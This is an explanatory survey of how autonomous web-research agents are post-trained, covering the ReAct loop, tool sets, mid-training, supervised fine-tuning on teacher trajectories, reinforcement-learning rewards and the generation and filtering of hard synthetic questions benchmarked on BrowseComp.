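# Post-training of autonomous web-research agents: synthetic data, reinforcement learning and long-form report generation

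## How a web-research agent works and the stages of its training

A web-research agent is a language model with access to a search engine and a few other tools. It takes a question, searches, opens pages, works out what to look for next, and continues until it returns either a short answer or a long report with citations. Several companies sell such agents under the name "deep research". OpenAI's launch post *Introducing deep research* (February 2025) states that one request takes 5 to 30 minutes.

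The companies publish little about how they train these products. Most of the technical detail comes from open models, whose developers release the weights and describe how they trained them. Outsiders infer much of what they believe about the closed systems from these open models. One of the fullest open descriptions is the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from a team at Alibaba.

### One request, step by step

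OpenAI's launch post includes part of the log of one attempt. The question comes from GAIA, a public benchmark of practical questions, and concerns conference papers that the journal *Scientific Reports* published in 2012. The agent has to name the nano-compound studied in the one paper that does not mention plasmons or plasmonics (a branch of optics).

The model starts with a note restating what it needs, then searches for nanoparticle papers in the journal from that year. A conference paper on plasmonic crystals turns up. The model opens a page and gets something unusable, perhaps because the site blocks automated visitors, so it considers looking for a cached copy and searches for specific phrases instead. That leads to four conference papers, some of them plasmonic and therefore out. It connects the set to a spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society, tries a laboratory's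 website for a list of the papers, and later follows a lead about graphene. The visible part of the log holds 19 tool calls. OpenAI withheld the rest, including the answer, to keep the benchmark question usable. (The notes are probably condensed: according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a second model summarises the reasoning in the ChatGPT product.)

Each round has the same three parts. The model writes a *thought*, $\tau$, which is free text about what it knows and what to try. It then writes an *action*, $a$, usually a tool call. The outside world returns an *observation*, $o$, such as a list of search results. In a condensed form of the Tongyi team's notation, the full record of an attempt, the *trajectory*, is

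$$\mathcal{H}_T = \big((\tau_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=0}^{T-1},\; \tau_T,\, a_T\big).$$

The inner bracket stands for the thought, action and observation of every round before the last, in order. In the GAIA attempt, $a_0$ is the first search and $o_0$ the page of results. The final action $a_T$ has no observation after it, because it is the answer itself. At each step the model produces the next thought and action from everything that came before:

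$$\tau_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}).$$

$\pi$ is the *policy*, which is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next thought and action. Training changes $\pi$ but cannot change the observations, which depend on what the web returns that day.

This alternation of reasoning and acting is known as ReAct, after a 2022 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. The Tongyi team chose it over more elaborate designs because it believed that general methods that use more computation tend to outlast hand-built structure. Its weakness is that the history keeps growing, while a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once (its *context window*). In its tests, the team limited each attempt to 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

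### The usual tools

Tongyi DeepResearch has five tools. *Search* takes one or more queries and returns the top Google results. *Visit* takes web addresses and a goal, and returns a summary of each page. A Python interpreter runs calculations, a Google Scholar tool finds academic papers, and a file parser reads uploaded documents. The instructions at the start of every attempt describe these tools to the model. To use one, the model writes a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software (the *harness*) then runs the call and adds the result to the history. Because *visit* returns a summary, the agent doesn't see details the summary omits unless it visits the page again to look for them.

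Other agents use mostly similar tools. *REDSearcher* (2026), an open framework for training search agents, includes Google Maps instead of Tongyi's file parser. The search agent in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has only search, open and find. OpenAI's deep research model can search, click, scroll, read files and run Python in a sandbox without internet access.

### Four stages of training

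In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This gives it language, many facts and the ability to read a page, but no practice in using tools. In *WebGPT*, an early OpenAI project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) noted that a model with only this training could not operate their text browser because it had not learned the format of valid commands. Agent developers seldom pre-train models themselves. The Tongyi team, for example, started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which roughly 3 billion are active for any one token.

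In *mid-training*, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from large quantities of synthetic agent material: questions broken into plans, first actions, reasoning over messy tool results, and choices between possible next steps. The Tongyi team did this in two passes, with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000, and mixed in some ordinary text so that the model would keep its general abilities. They argue that a base model that skips this stage has to learn how an agent behaves and what its developers want from it at the same time, and that these goals can conflict. *AREX* (2026), a more recent research agent, splits the stage by content, with browsing-heavy tasks first and expert reasoning problems afterwards. It is hard to tell from finished systems how much mid-training contributes on its own. Meituan's LongCat team acknowledge in the *LongCat-DeepResearch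 Technical Report* (2026) that their scores do not separate the effect of any one training stage.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on selected demonstrations. Typically, an already capable model attempts a set of questions, the developers discard the attempts that fail a check, and the new model learns to reproduce the rest, including the thoughts and tool calls. For *QUEST* (2026), an open research agent, the demonstrations came from Tongyi DeepResearch. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Huawei, describes SFT as good at teaching formats and tool conventions but limited beyond that. The model tends to copy one way of breaking up a problem. It also trains only on continuing the demonstrator's history, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

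*Reinforcement learning* (RL) supplies that practice. The model under training attempts the question itself, with working tools, and such an attempt is a *rollout*. (A teacher's demonstration is a trajectory too, but not a rollout.) The attempt then receives a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable. The most common algorithm in open work, GRPO, does this by comparing several attempts at the same question. In symbols, RL looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward,

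$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{H} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(q, \mathcal{H})\big], \qquad R(q, \mathcal{H}) = g\big(\hat{y}(\mathcal{H}),\, y^*_q\big),$$

where $q$ is the question, $\hat{y}(\mathcal{H})$ the answer at the end of the rollout, $y^*_q$ the stored correct answer, and $g$ a procedure that compares the two. For Tongyi DeepResearch the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As Li and colleagues note, nobody has to demonstrate a good search for this to work; a question, its answer and a reliable $g$ are enough. The price is that a rollout with dozens of tool calls may yield a single bit of feedback, with no indication of which call helped.

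OpenAI's published account covers the last of these stages, reinforcement learning. In its launch post, OpenAI credits "end-to-end reinforcement learning" on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and the system card adds some safety data. OpenAI plausibly also used mid-training or demonstrations on research tasks, but that is a guess based on the open recipes.

### Answers that a program can check, and reports that it cannot

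Everything in the RL formula depends on $g$, and for many of the requests people actually make, nobody has a good one.

Short-answer tasks are easy to grade. One of the Tongyi team's synthetic training questions describes an unnamed mounted infantry unit through clues about a mineral discovery, a commemorative coin and a war, then asks which other regiment the unit's successor changed places with in the 1930s. The stored answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment. An agent may need a long search to find this answer, but checking it is quick. Developers usually have a language model do the checking, because an agent might write "the 12th US Cavalry" and still be right.

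In an example from OpenAI's launch post for deep research, a user asks for smartphone adoption figures for twenty countries, the percentage of people in each who want to learn another language, and advice on where to launch a translation app. Deep research returned a long table with recommendations. In the language column, the entry for the United States is the share of people who regret losing a foreign language, and the entries for Germany, France and Italry rest on a Europe-wide figure about whether everyone ought to speak one. Neither is the percentage the user asked for. These may be the best figures available, in which case using them is sensible, or the agent may have missed better surveys. Either way, there is no reference answer to check the report against. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) attributes the difficulty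 of evaluating long reports to this lack of reference answers.

According to OpenAI's system card, its training data ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended tasks with *rubrics*, or lists of grading criteria, and a reasoning model graded both. Early open projects trained mostly on short-answer questions. Tongyi DeepResearch, for example, defines the agent's final action as an in-depth report for the user, but its RL reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The paper lists report fidelity among the areas that still need improvement. Later open projects train on reports directly, but they first need tasks with trustworthy criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is one of several attempts to create such tasks.

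### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the test researchers cite most often for short-answer search. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote the questions. A writer picks a person, place or thing, chooses several properties that together should identify it, and asks for the answer that matches them all. One writer asked for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than thirty years in law enforcement.

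Each of these clues fits too many people to be much use as a search query, but confirming them for a candidate series is quick. The writers checked that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of deep research also failed. Some questions may have a second valid answer, because a writer who starts from the answer can verify that it fits but can hardly rule out every other series.

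Allabadi and colleagues also give a rough estimate of how much the repeated loop helps. A simple open program that sends one query, reads the top page and answers got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right. A version that split each question into parts and kept searching got 10%. That is only six questions, and commercial systems from Anthropic and Google scored zero on the same set, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard the test was in mid-2025 than of which design is best.

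### From WebGPT to general models

WebGPT already had most of the ingredients of a trained web-research agent in 2021. Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll, find text and quote passages. They trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then collected some 21,500 human comparisons of pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict them. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. RL played a minor part, and the team left it out of the main evaluation. People preferred the RL-trained model to the imitation-only one 58% of the time, compared with 68% for generating 64 answers without RL and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating.

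By February 2025 the emphasis had shifted towards RL. OpenAI built deep research on an early version of its o3 reasoning model and presented RL as the source of its research skill. Open versions followed within months. Search-R1, which *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) treats as the representative early baseline, applied RL to existing question sets such as HotpotQA, whose questions can usually be answered from two Wikipedia passages. That autumn, Tongyi DeepResearch trained on much harder synthetic questions and scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research. Open agents trained to write long reports, such as DR Tulu, appeared towards the end of the year.

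Since then, developers have increasingly trained general-purpose models to do web research. The RL tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) include 50,275 for search agents, about twice the number for coding agents, and MiMo-V2-Flash has 150,000 search tasks and 90,000 coding tasks. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL for search alongside coding and general tool use, and Meituan uses its web-research data to train its general models. *GLM-5* (2026) reports BrowseComp among a range of agent tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a BrowseComp score of 91.5% in a long table of results.

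In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), RL on search tasks alone improved a Hunyuan3 model's searching but lowered its results on most general benchmarks, especially in mathematics, science and logic. The paper's remedy was a second stage that trains search together with other domains. MiMo's developers, by contrast, report that large-scale agent RL for coding also helped with mathematics and general reasoning. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that developers cannot assume search training will leave a model's other skills intact.

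## Generating hard questions with known answers

Training on short-answer tasks requires thousands of questions that are hard to research but easy to grade. Most existing question sets are too easy, and people write hard questions slowly, so the developers of open agents generate most of their questions automatically, starting from an answer and working backwards to a question.

### Why existing questions fall short

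Questions in HotpotQA and similar *multi-hop* datasets require finding several facts in a fixed order. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solver must identify the scientist who solved the Enigma code, then his birthplace, then the country whose capital that is. Each step produces a name that makes a good query for the next step.

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), which describes an agent from Alibaba, sorts questions into three levels. A model can answer Level 1 questions from memory or with one search. Level 2 consists of multi-hop questions, which may need many steps but have a clear path to the answer. Level 3 questions, like those in BrowseComp, describe several related things vaguely and offer no obvious place to start. A multi-hop question typically takes an agent only one or two rounds of searching, so it gives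 little practice in comparing candidates or abandoning a bad lead.

People can write Level 3 questions, but not quickly. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) relied on 17 annotators for the 300 questions in *K-BrowseComp*, a Korean test modelled on BrowseComp, and then checked every question themselves. Xia and colleagues generated 52,138 questions for $571.80, or about one cent each.

Training on BrowseComp's own questions would spoil the test, and it may not work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried it in *WebSailor-V2* and got substantially worse results than with synthetic questions. They give no figures, but suspect the human-written questions are too few and too irregular for a model to generalise from.

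### Working backwards from an answer

Developers build the questions from connected facts. These may be web pages and the links between them, or a *knowledge graph*, in which the nodes are entities such as people, places and films and the edges are relationships between them. A program selects a small connected part of this material (a *subgraph*) and picks one node, or a fact about it, as the answer. A language model writes a question from the other nodes and replaces specific details with vague ones, a step called obfuscation. The developers then check the answer and discard questions that are too easy.

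*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises ASearcher's method, a simple form of obfuscation. The method starts from an easy question and repeats two operations: *injection* replaces a name with a descriptive fact, and *fuzzing* replaces a specific detail with a vaguer one. For example, if the question is "Who directed *Titanic*?", injection could replace the title with "the 1997 film starring Leonardo DiCaprio", and then replace DiCaprio's name with "the actor who won the Academy Award for *The Revenant*". Fuzzing might change "1997" to "the late 1990s". The stored answer is still James Cameron, but Randall Wallace is now also correct, because he directed DiCaprio in *The Man in the Iron Mask* (1998).

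*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds its questions from random walks through two public knowledge graphs. Each walk has five to nine steps and moves only to nodes with four to eight outgoing links. Nodes with many more links tend to be famous and easy to guess, while nodes with fewer tend to lead nowhere. A language model chooses the most relevant qualifying node at each step, so the walk is only partly random. The answer is an attribute of the last node. Gemini 2.5 Pro obscures the clues along the path, for instance by turning a date into a range.

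*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from the links between real web pages. It starts from a random page in about 77 gigabytes of stored web data, follows the page's outgoing links, and extracts the entities that bear on the page's main theme. That theme becomes the answer, and a model writes a question that requires following several of the links. Using more linked pages makes the question harder. The model then replaces the entities' names with vague descriptions, because an agent could otherwise skip the reasoning by searching for a distinctive name.

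WebSailor starts with an obscure entity from the database Wikidata, browses the web for related entities, and keeps extending the graph from randomly chosen nodes. This produces a dense network with many overlapping paths, from which it samples subgraphs of different shapes. It then makes details vague, so that an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s" and the founder of an institution becomes someone with the initial F. One question describes an early Christian hymn whose author died around the middle of the fifth century, and asks for the scientific record of past environmental conditions that ends in the year of his death. The answer is a tree-ring chronology for the years 300 to 450. Li and colleagues found that people could not solve questions like this one within two hours.

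The resulting data sets vary widely in size. DeepDive's has 3,250 questions (the paper gives 3,090 elsewhere), OpenSeeker's has about 11,700, and Xia and colleagues' has more than 50,000. Du and colleagues list the sizes of both WebSailor sets as unknown.

### Chains, trees and loops

Longer questions are not necessarily harder, so several teams try to control how the clues depend on one another. Xia and colleagues, whose system is called InfoSeek, nest one puzzle inside another. Let $S(c)$ be the set of entities that satisfy a clue $c$. A flat question has several clues and one entity that satisfies them all: Alan Turing is the person who took a doctorate at Princeton in 1938, was born in London and studied at Cambridge. A nested question $x$ has clues $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and also sub-questions $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Its answer is

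$$A(x) = S(c_1) \cap \dots \cap S(c_n) \cap A(y_1) \cap \dots \cap A(y_m).$$

The intersection makes sense only if each $A(y_j)$ is the set of candidates that fit the sub-question's answer. For example, if the question describes Cambridge only by its founding and location, the agent must identify the university before it can use that clue to find Turing.

InfoSeek builds such questions as trees, with the answer at the root. One agent plans where the tree should grow. Another reads the relevant page and either adds enough facts about a node to identify it without its name or follows a link to make the tree deeper. Without a search tool, Qwen2.5-72B failed on 88% of questions with three nodes and 94% of those with seven or more. This is only modest evidence that the method controls difficulty, because a test without search mostly measures what the model remembers. In the conference version,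 Xia, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a revised process that grows a tree outward from a seed page, samples part of it, and adds constraints that lead back through it.

*REDSearcher* measures structure by *treewidth*, a concept from graph theory. To compute it, place the graph's nodes in overlapping groups and arrange the groups as a tree. Every pair of linked nodes must share a group, and the groups that contain any given node must be connected. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth $k$ is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. Roughly, $k+1$ is the number of unknowns an agent has to consider together. With $N$ steps and $d$ candidates at each, *REDSearcher* approximates the reasoning cost as

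$$O(N \cdot d^{\,k+1}).$$

With five steps and ten candidates per step, a chain ($k=1$) gives about 500 combinations, a loop ($k=2$) about 5,000, and four unknowns that all depend on one another ($k=3$) about 50,000. Any tree also has a treewidth of 1, so by this measure InfoSeek's nested trees are no more complex than a chain, however many nodes they have.

In WebSailor-V2, Li and colleagues reach a similar view without using treewidth. They argue that growing a graph outward from a seed mostly produces trees, so they look for extra connections that close loops. The denser graph has too many subgraphs to list, so they sample them with random walks. They also spread the answers over nodes in different structural positions, so the agent does not always look for the same kind of node.

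A question can contain a loop and still be easy. *REDSearcher* gives the example of a question asking for the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. The clues link the film, director and actress to one another, but a single page about the film could contain the answer. *REDSearcher* therefore also controls *dispersion*, the smallest number of documents needed to gather all the necessary facts. Some of its questions also require a particular tool, for example by describing a city as about two hours' drive west of another place. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about 40% of a sample correctly, and people with 30 minutes to search solved 47%.

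### Second valid answers

Obfuscation makes a question harder by letting more candidates fit each clue, and it can easily let in one too many. Suppose the answer is one of 10,000 composers, and the question gives three independent vague clues that fit 4%, 2.5% and 3% of them. The first clue leaves 400 composers, and the first two together leave about 10. All three leave

$$10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.025 \times 0.03 = 0.3$$

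accidental matches on average, besides the intended answer. The chance of at least one is about $1 - e^{-0.3} \approx 26\%$, so roughly a quarter of such questions have a second valid answer. An agent that finds it receives no reward for correct work.

A fourth clue that fits 3% of composers would cut the risk of ambiguity to about 1%, but real clues are seldom independent. Suppose the first two clues point to a particular city, and 30% of the ten remaining composers fit the third clue because they all studied there. Then three accidental matches remain on average, and about 95% of such questions are ambiguous. Adding clues can also make a question too easy, because an agent can ignore the other clues if one of them fits only one composer. Xia and colleagues call a question with several answers *underdetermined* and one that a single clue can answer *overdetermined*. To avoid overdetermined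 questions, they choose clues so that no clue's set of candidates lies entirely inside another's.

Checking whether a question has a second correct answer is harder. OpenSeeker gives a model the facts behind the question and discards the question if the model cannot work out the stored answer. Xia and colleagues give a model the source pages along with some irrelevant ones, and drop questions that have a wrong answer or several possible ones. Both checks catch questions whose stored answer does not follow from the evidence, but neither can find a second answer on a page the model was not given.

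Some checks on a question require searching the web. *REDSearcher* runs a strong agent on each question several times and keeps the question only if at least one attempt reaches the stored answer. It then discards questions for which the agent found plausible alternative answers. The developers describe this as a heuristic and not a guarantee. Annotators with university-level education examined 500 of the questions and approved more than 85% of them. For the questions used for reinforcement learning, the developers added a verifier agent that does its own searches, and human evaluators found that it reduced the error rate to a tenth of the original.

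Even the examples chosen for a paper can contain mistakes. One sample question in WebSailor is about a musical piece that is associated with a South American capital and whose composer trained in western Colombia. The printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. This is almost certainly an error, though it may not be in the training data.

### Filtering by difficulty

The difficulty filter that needs the least compute removes questions that a model can answer from memory. Xia and colleagues discarded the 2% of questions that Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly without searching, and OpenSeeker has a similar filter. For DeepDive, Lu and colleagues also let a model such as GPT-4o attempt each question four times with basic search, and kept only the questions it failed every time.

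A filter like DeepDive's, which keeps the questions an agent fails, can raise the share of questions with wrong stored answers, because a good agent will fail to match those answers. For example, if 100 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong stored answers and the agent fails on 30% of the other 900, the filter keeps 270 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 10% to 27%, so a hard set needs more checking than an easy one.

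*Pass-rate filtering* removes questions that a model answers correctly on every attempt or on none. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that searches fixed document collections. Its developers apply this filter after the model to be trained has attempted each synthetic question eight times. The model has little left to learn from a question it always answers correctly. If all eight attempts fail, the question may be too hard or its answer may be wrong, and either way RL has no successful attempt to reinforce. A judge model then compares the remaining questions with the agent's final responses and removes any questions that look ambiguous or wrong. The two steps left 1,218 BrowseComp-style questions for the first round of training and 1,336 for the second.

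However, eight attempts are a small sample. If the model can solve a question 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$, and the filter will discard a question that might have been useful. There is some evidence of this loss. After RL on the BrowseComp-style questions, the agent succeeded at least once on 37.2% of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, even though the filter had kept these questions out of training. Luck in the new attempts probably accounts for part of this. *KARL* partly compensates by generating and filtering new questions with the improved model before the second round.

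Developers also disagree about how much a plain search should reveal. *REDSearcher* enters each question into a search engine and drops it unless the answer appears in the snippets of the top 50 results, on the grounds that the web may not otherwise support the answer. Lee and colleagues apply the opposite rule to the 100 machine-written questions in K-BrowseComp, which also contains human-written ones. If a few searches turn up the answer, they consider the question too easy and have their agent rewrite it. *REDSearcher*'s rule still leaves some difficulty, since an agent has to recognise the right name among 50 snippets, but it favours answers that search engines index well.

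### How much the questions matter

DeepDive provides the cleanest comparison of training questions. Lu and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on demonstrations for either HotpotQA questions or their own synthetic ones. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, the model scored 1.9% before training, 4.9% after training on HotpotQA and 7.5% after training on the synthetic questions. They then trained their best model from this stage with RL on each set, and it scored 9.2% with HotpotQA and 12.0% with the synthetic questions. Each gap is only about seven answers, but the models trained on synthetic questions also scored higher on the three other benchmarks at both stages, so the advantage is probably real.

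Xia and colleagues report a much bigger difference. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 pages, while a model trained on HotpotQA and the simpler Natural Questions scored 3.0%. But their model first learned from demonstrations, while they describe the weaker model's training as RL only, so the questions may account for only part of the gap.

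OpenSeeker's comparison has a similar problem. A model trained on its 11,700 examples scored 29.5% on BrowseComp, against 24.5% for one trained on 10,000 examples from WebSailor-V2. But Du and colleagues also changed how they produced the demonstrations, and they tested on only 200 BrowseComp questions, so the five-point gap could be due to chance.

Human involvement still seems to help. Lu and colleagues built a second set of 3,272 questions by pairing annotators with OpenAI's o3 model. The annotators chose websites and facts, wrote questions with the model, and discarded any that it answered wrongly or that had several plausible answers. A model trained on this set scored 22.2% on the full BrowseComp test, compared with 15.3% for the automatic set of almost the same size. However, the annotators worked from BrowseComp's nine subject areas, so part of the gain may come from the questions'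 similarity to the test. On SEAL-0, a benchmark that requires choosing between different search results, the score fell slightly.

### Puzzles, changing facts and overlap with tests

Questions like "Which tree-ring record ends in the year this hymn writer died?" may teach persistence, but they are unlike most real requests, and the skill may not carry over. In *KARL*, training only on BrowseComp-style questions raised the BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 59.6 but barely changed the average on four other search benchmarks, which went from 51.2 to 51.3. Adding questions that call for short biomedical reports raised that average to 53.7. Lu and colleagues noticed that DeepDive, after training mainly on difficult questions, tended to search more than it needed to.

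Synthetic questions also differ from human-written ones. For K-BrowseComp, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the text alone. Given one question of each kind, it would pick out the synthetic one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The synthetic questions were longer and much more often about science, which probably made them easier to distinguish.

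One remedy is to start from real users' questions. *SearchArt* (2026) does this in a separate track, where the developers deploy a search agent to users, have people filter the resulting material, and generate more questions in the same style.

A stored answer can also become wrong after the question has passed every check, because facts change. A knowledge graph is a snapshot, while the agent may be searching today's web. Lee and colleagues required their annotators to write questions whose answers stay the same over time. *REDSearcher*'s tool-based clues are more likely to become outdated, since one identifies a scholar by an approximate number of citations. WebSailor-V2 keeps the search queries and web addresses behind each fact, which should at least make old questions easier to recheck.

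A synthetic question can also repeat a test question, since both may draw on the same web pages. Lu and colleagues looked for runs of ten tokens shared between BrowseComp and their training sets. By their criterion, 99.0% of the test questions were clean with respect to the automatic set and 97.7% with respect to the set that annotators helped to write. This method catches copied wording but misses paraphrases. *KARL*'s developers looked for paraphrases too. They retrieved the ten synthetic questions most similar to each existing question and had a judge model identify those with the same meaning. They checked the 600 BrowseComp-Plus questions they had set aside for data generation, but tested the agent on the other 230. Both groups of questions draw on the same pages, so a synthetic question could still repeat a test question.

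## Learning from demonstrations

Even when a training question has a known answer, a model that has hardly used a search tool will rarely reach it by trial and error. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. This is called *distillation* when another model, the *teacher*, provides the demonstrations for the model being trained, the *student*.

### Selecting the teacher's attempts

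For *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the teacher and had it attempt each of about 6,000 questions from a public set 16 times. The teacher could search a stored collection of web pages, open a page and find a phrase in it, but it could not see the stored answers. The developers removed attempts that ran out of context, contained malformed tool calls or reached no conclusion, which left about 97,000 trajectories. They then kept the roughly 55,000 with the right answer. Sampling many attempts and discarding those that fail a check is called *rejection sampling*.

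Rejection sampling favours easy questions, because a question that the teacher solves in all 16 attempts supplies 16 times as many demonstrations as one it solves once. The teacher was right nearly every time on about 30% of the questions and wrong nearly every time on more than 20%. *REDSearcher* avoids this imbalance by keeping one trajectory per question. It also drops trajectories with many failed tool calls so that the student doesn't learn bad habits.

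For WebSailor, Li and colleagues kept only correct trajectories with more than five tool calls and no more than 32,000 tokens. The minimum removes easy searches. They set the maximum because the student handled long contexts less well than the teacher, but this cap may have limited what the student could learn, since many of WebSailor's failures came from running out of context.

### Leaving tool results out of the loss

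The student learns by predicting the next token, but only for the parts of a trajectory that a model wrote. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the tokens, and let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ belongs to a thought, a tool call or the final answer, and 0 if it came from the user or a tool. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \,\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The tool results are still part of $x_{<i}$, so the student conditions on each page when it predicts its next action. The loss excludes the tokens of the page.

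When the agent is in use, the search engine supplies the results, so the model never has to write them. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, explains that masking tool results from the loss is meant to teach the model to reason and choose actions without teaching it to reproduce what the environment returns. A model that learned to reproduce tool results might invent a search result instead of waiting for one. Tool results can also make up most of a trajectory. If 50,000 of a trajectory's 60,000 tokens were page text, five sixths of an unmasked loss would come from predicting the wording of web pages.

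*ABSeeker* (2026) also varies the weight of the model's own steps. A step with score $r$ has weight $2\sigma(2(r-1))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A neutral step ($r=1$) has weight 1, and a step with a score of 0 would have about 0.24. The training set includes 3,000 failed OpenSeeker trajectories and 5,500 successful ones, presumably because a failed search can still contain good steps.

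### Rewriting the demonstrations

WebSailor's teachers were open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which wrote long thoughts in a distinctive style. Li and colleagues expected this to cause two problems. The student might copy the style and fail to develop its own way of exploring, and over dozens of tool calls the thoughts would fill the context window. They therefore deleted the thoughts, kept the actions and results, and had a second model $\pi^*$ write a short justification for each step:

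$$\hat\tau_t \sim \pi^*(\tau \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, a_t, o_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ is the history with its thoughts already rewritten, $a_t$ is the teacher's action and $o_t$ is the result. The second model's input therefore includes the result of the action it is justifying, which the agent will not have when it chooses an action. Some rewritten thoughts may be more confident than the evidence at that point supported. The paper's experiments do not isolate the effect of the rewriting, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

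For OpenSeeker, Du and colleagues changed the tool results instead. While the teacher worked, another model summarised every result except the latest. For training, they restored the full results, so the student had to reproduce the teacher's decisions from a much messier history. They hoped it would learn to pick out the relevant information itself. They kept the teacher's original reasoning, which was probably more practical with OpenSeeker's context window of 256,000 tokens.

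### Mid-training on fragments of agent work

Mid-training can use hundreds of billions of tokens, and complete searches are too slow and expensive to collect at that scale. Much of the data therefore consists of fragments that a model can write without calling any tools. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the method behind Tongyi DeepResearch.

The raw material includes web text, old search results and trajectories left over from other training. A model turns it into short factual statements and files each under the entity it concerns. The entry for Paris, for example, includes the Louvre's visitor numbers, a political row over bedbugs and Airbus's orders at the 2025 air show. A model then uses these statements to write a roundabout question about which buyer at the show placed as many firm orders as options (Riyadh Air).

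To produce *planning* data, a model breaks the question into parts and writes a first tool call without executing it. Su and colleagues observed that the quality of this first step correlates strongly with success on the whole task. They know which facts the question requires, so a judge model can estimate whether the first step would lead to those facts, and they discard steps that probably would not.

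Generating *reasoning* data takes two steps. The model first answers each part of the question from memory, then receives the relevant facts and corrects its draft. A model that has the facts from the start tends to combine them mechanically, which is poor practice for reasoning over incomplete information. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, the developers filter the results by length and answer consistency.

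To make *decision* data, developers start from an existing trajectory and have a model add other thoughts and tool calls the agent could have chosen at each step. They then rewrite the trajectory as a series of choices among the original and added options, with the agent still making its original decisions. This is meant to teach the student to weigh alternatives, since a normal demonstration shows only one path.

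The first mid-training pass uses about 200 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000, mostly planning and reasoning data with some short decision sequences. The second uses about 100 billion tokens of higher-quality decision data in sequences of up to 128,000. The Tongyi team also adds simulated tool-calling data from tasks other than web research. After mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, Su and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 39.9% on BrowseComp.

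*REDSearcher* uses the same two context lengths but divides the skills differently. The 32,000-token stage teaches *grounding*, which means extracting the facts relevant to a query from a mix of useful and irrelevant documents. It also teaches planning, which means separating what the model can look up now from what it must narrow down later. In the 128,000-token stage, the model practises complete loops of action and feedback. For short tasks, a language model generates the tools and their responses. Long searches run in a local copy of part of the web, because generated web pages would soon contradict each other.

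The developers fine-tuned a model after each stage, which gives one of the few direct measurements of what mid-training adds. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions.

| Test (score, %) | No mid-training | After grounding | After planning | After tool use and long searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 34.7 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
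| BrowseComp-ZH | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 38.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.3 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| GAIA | 77.4 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| Average | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 47.4 |

About two thirds of the rise in the average comes from BrowseComp-ZH, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam falls slightly. Each stage also adds data, so the table cannot show whether the type of data or the amount caused the rise.

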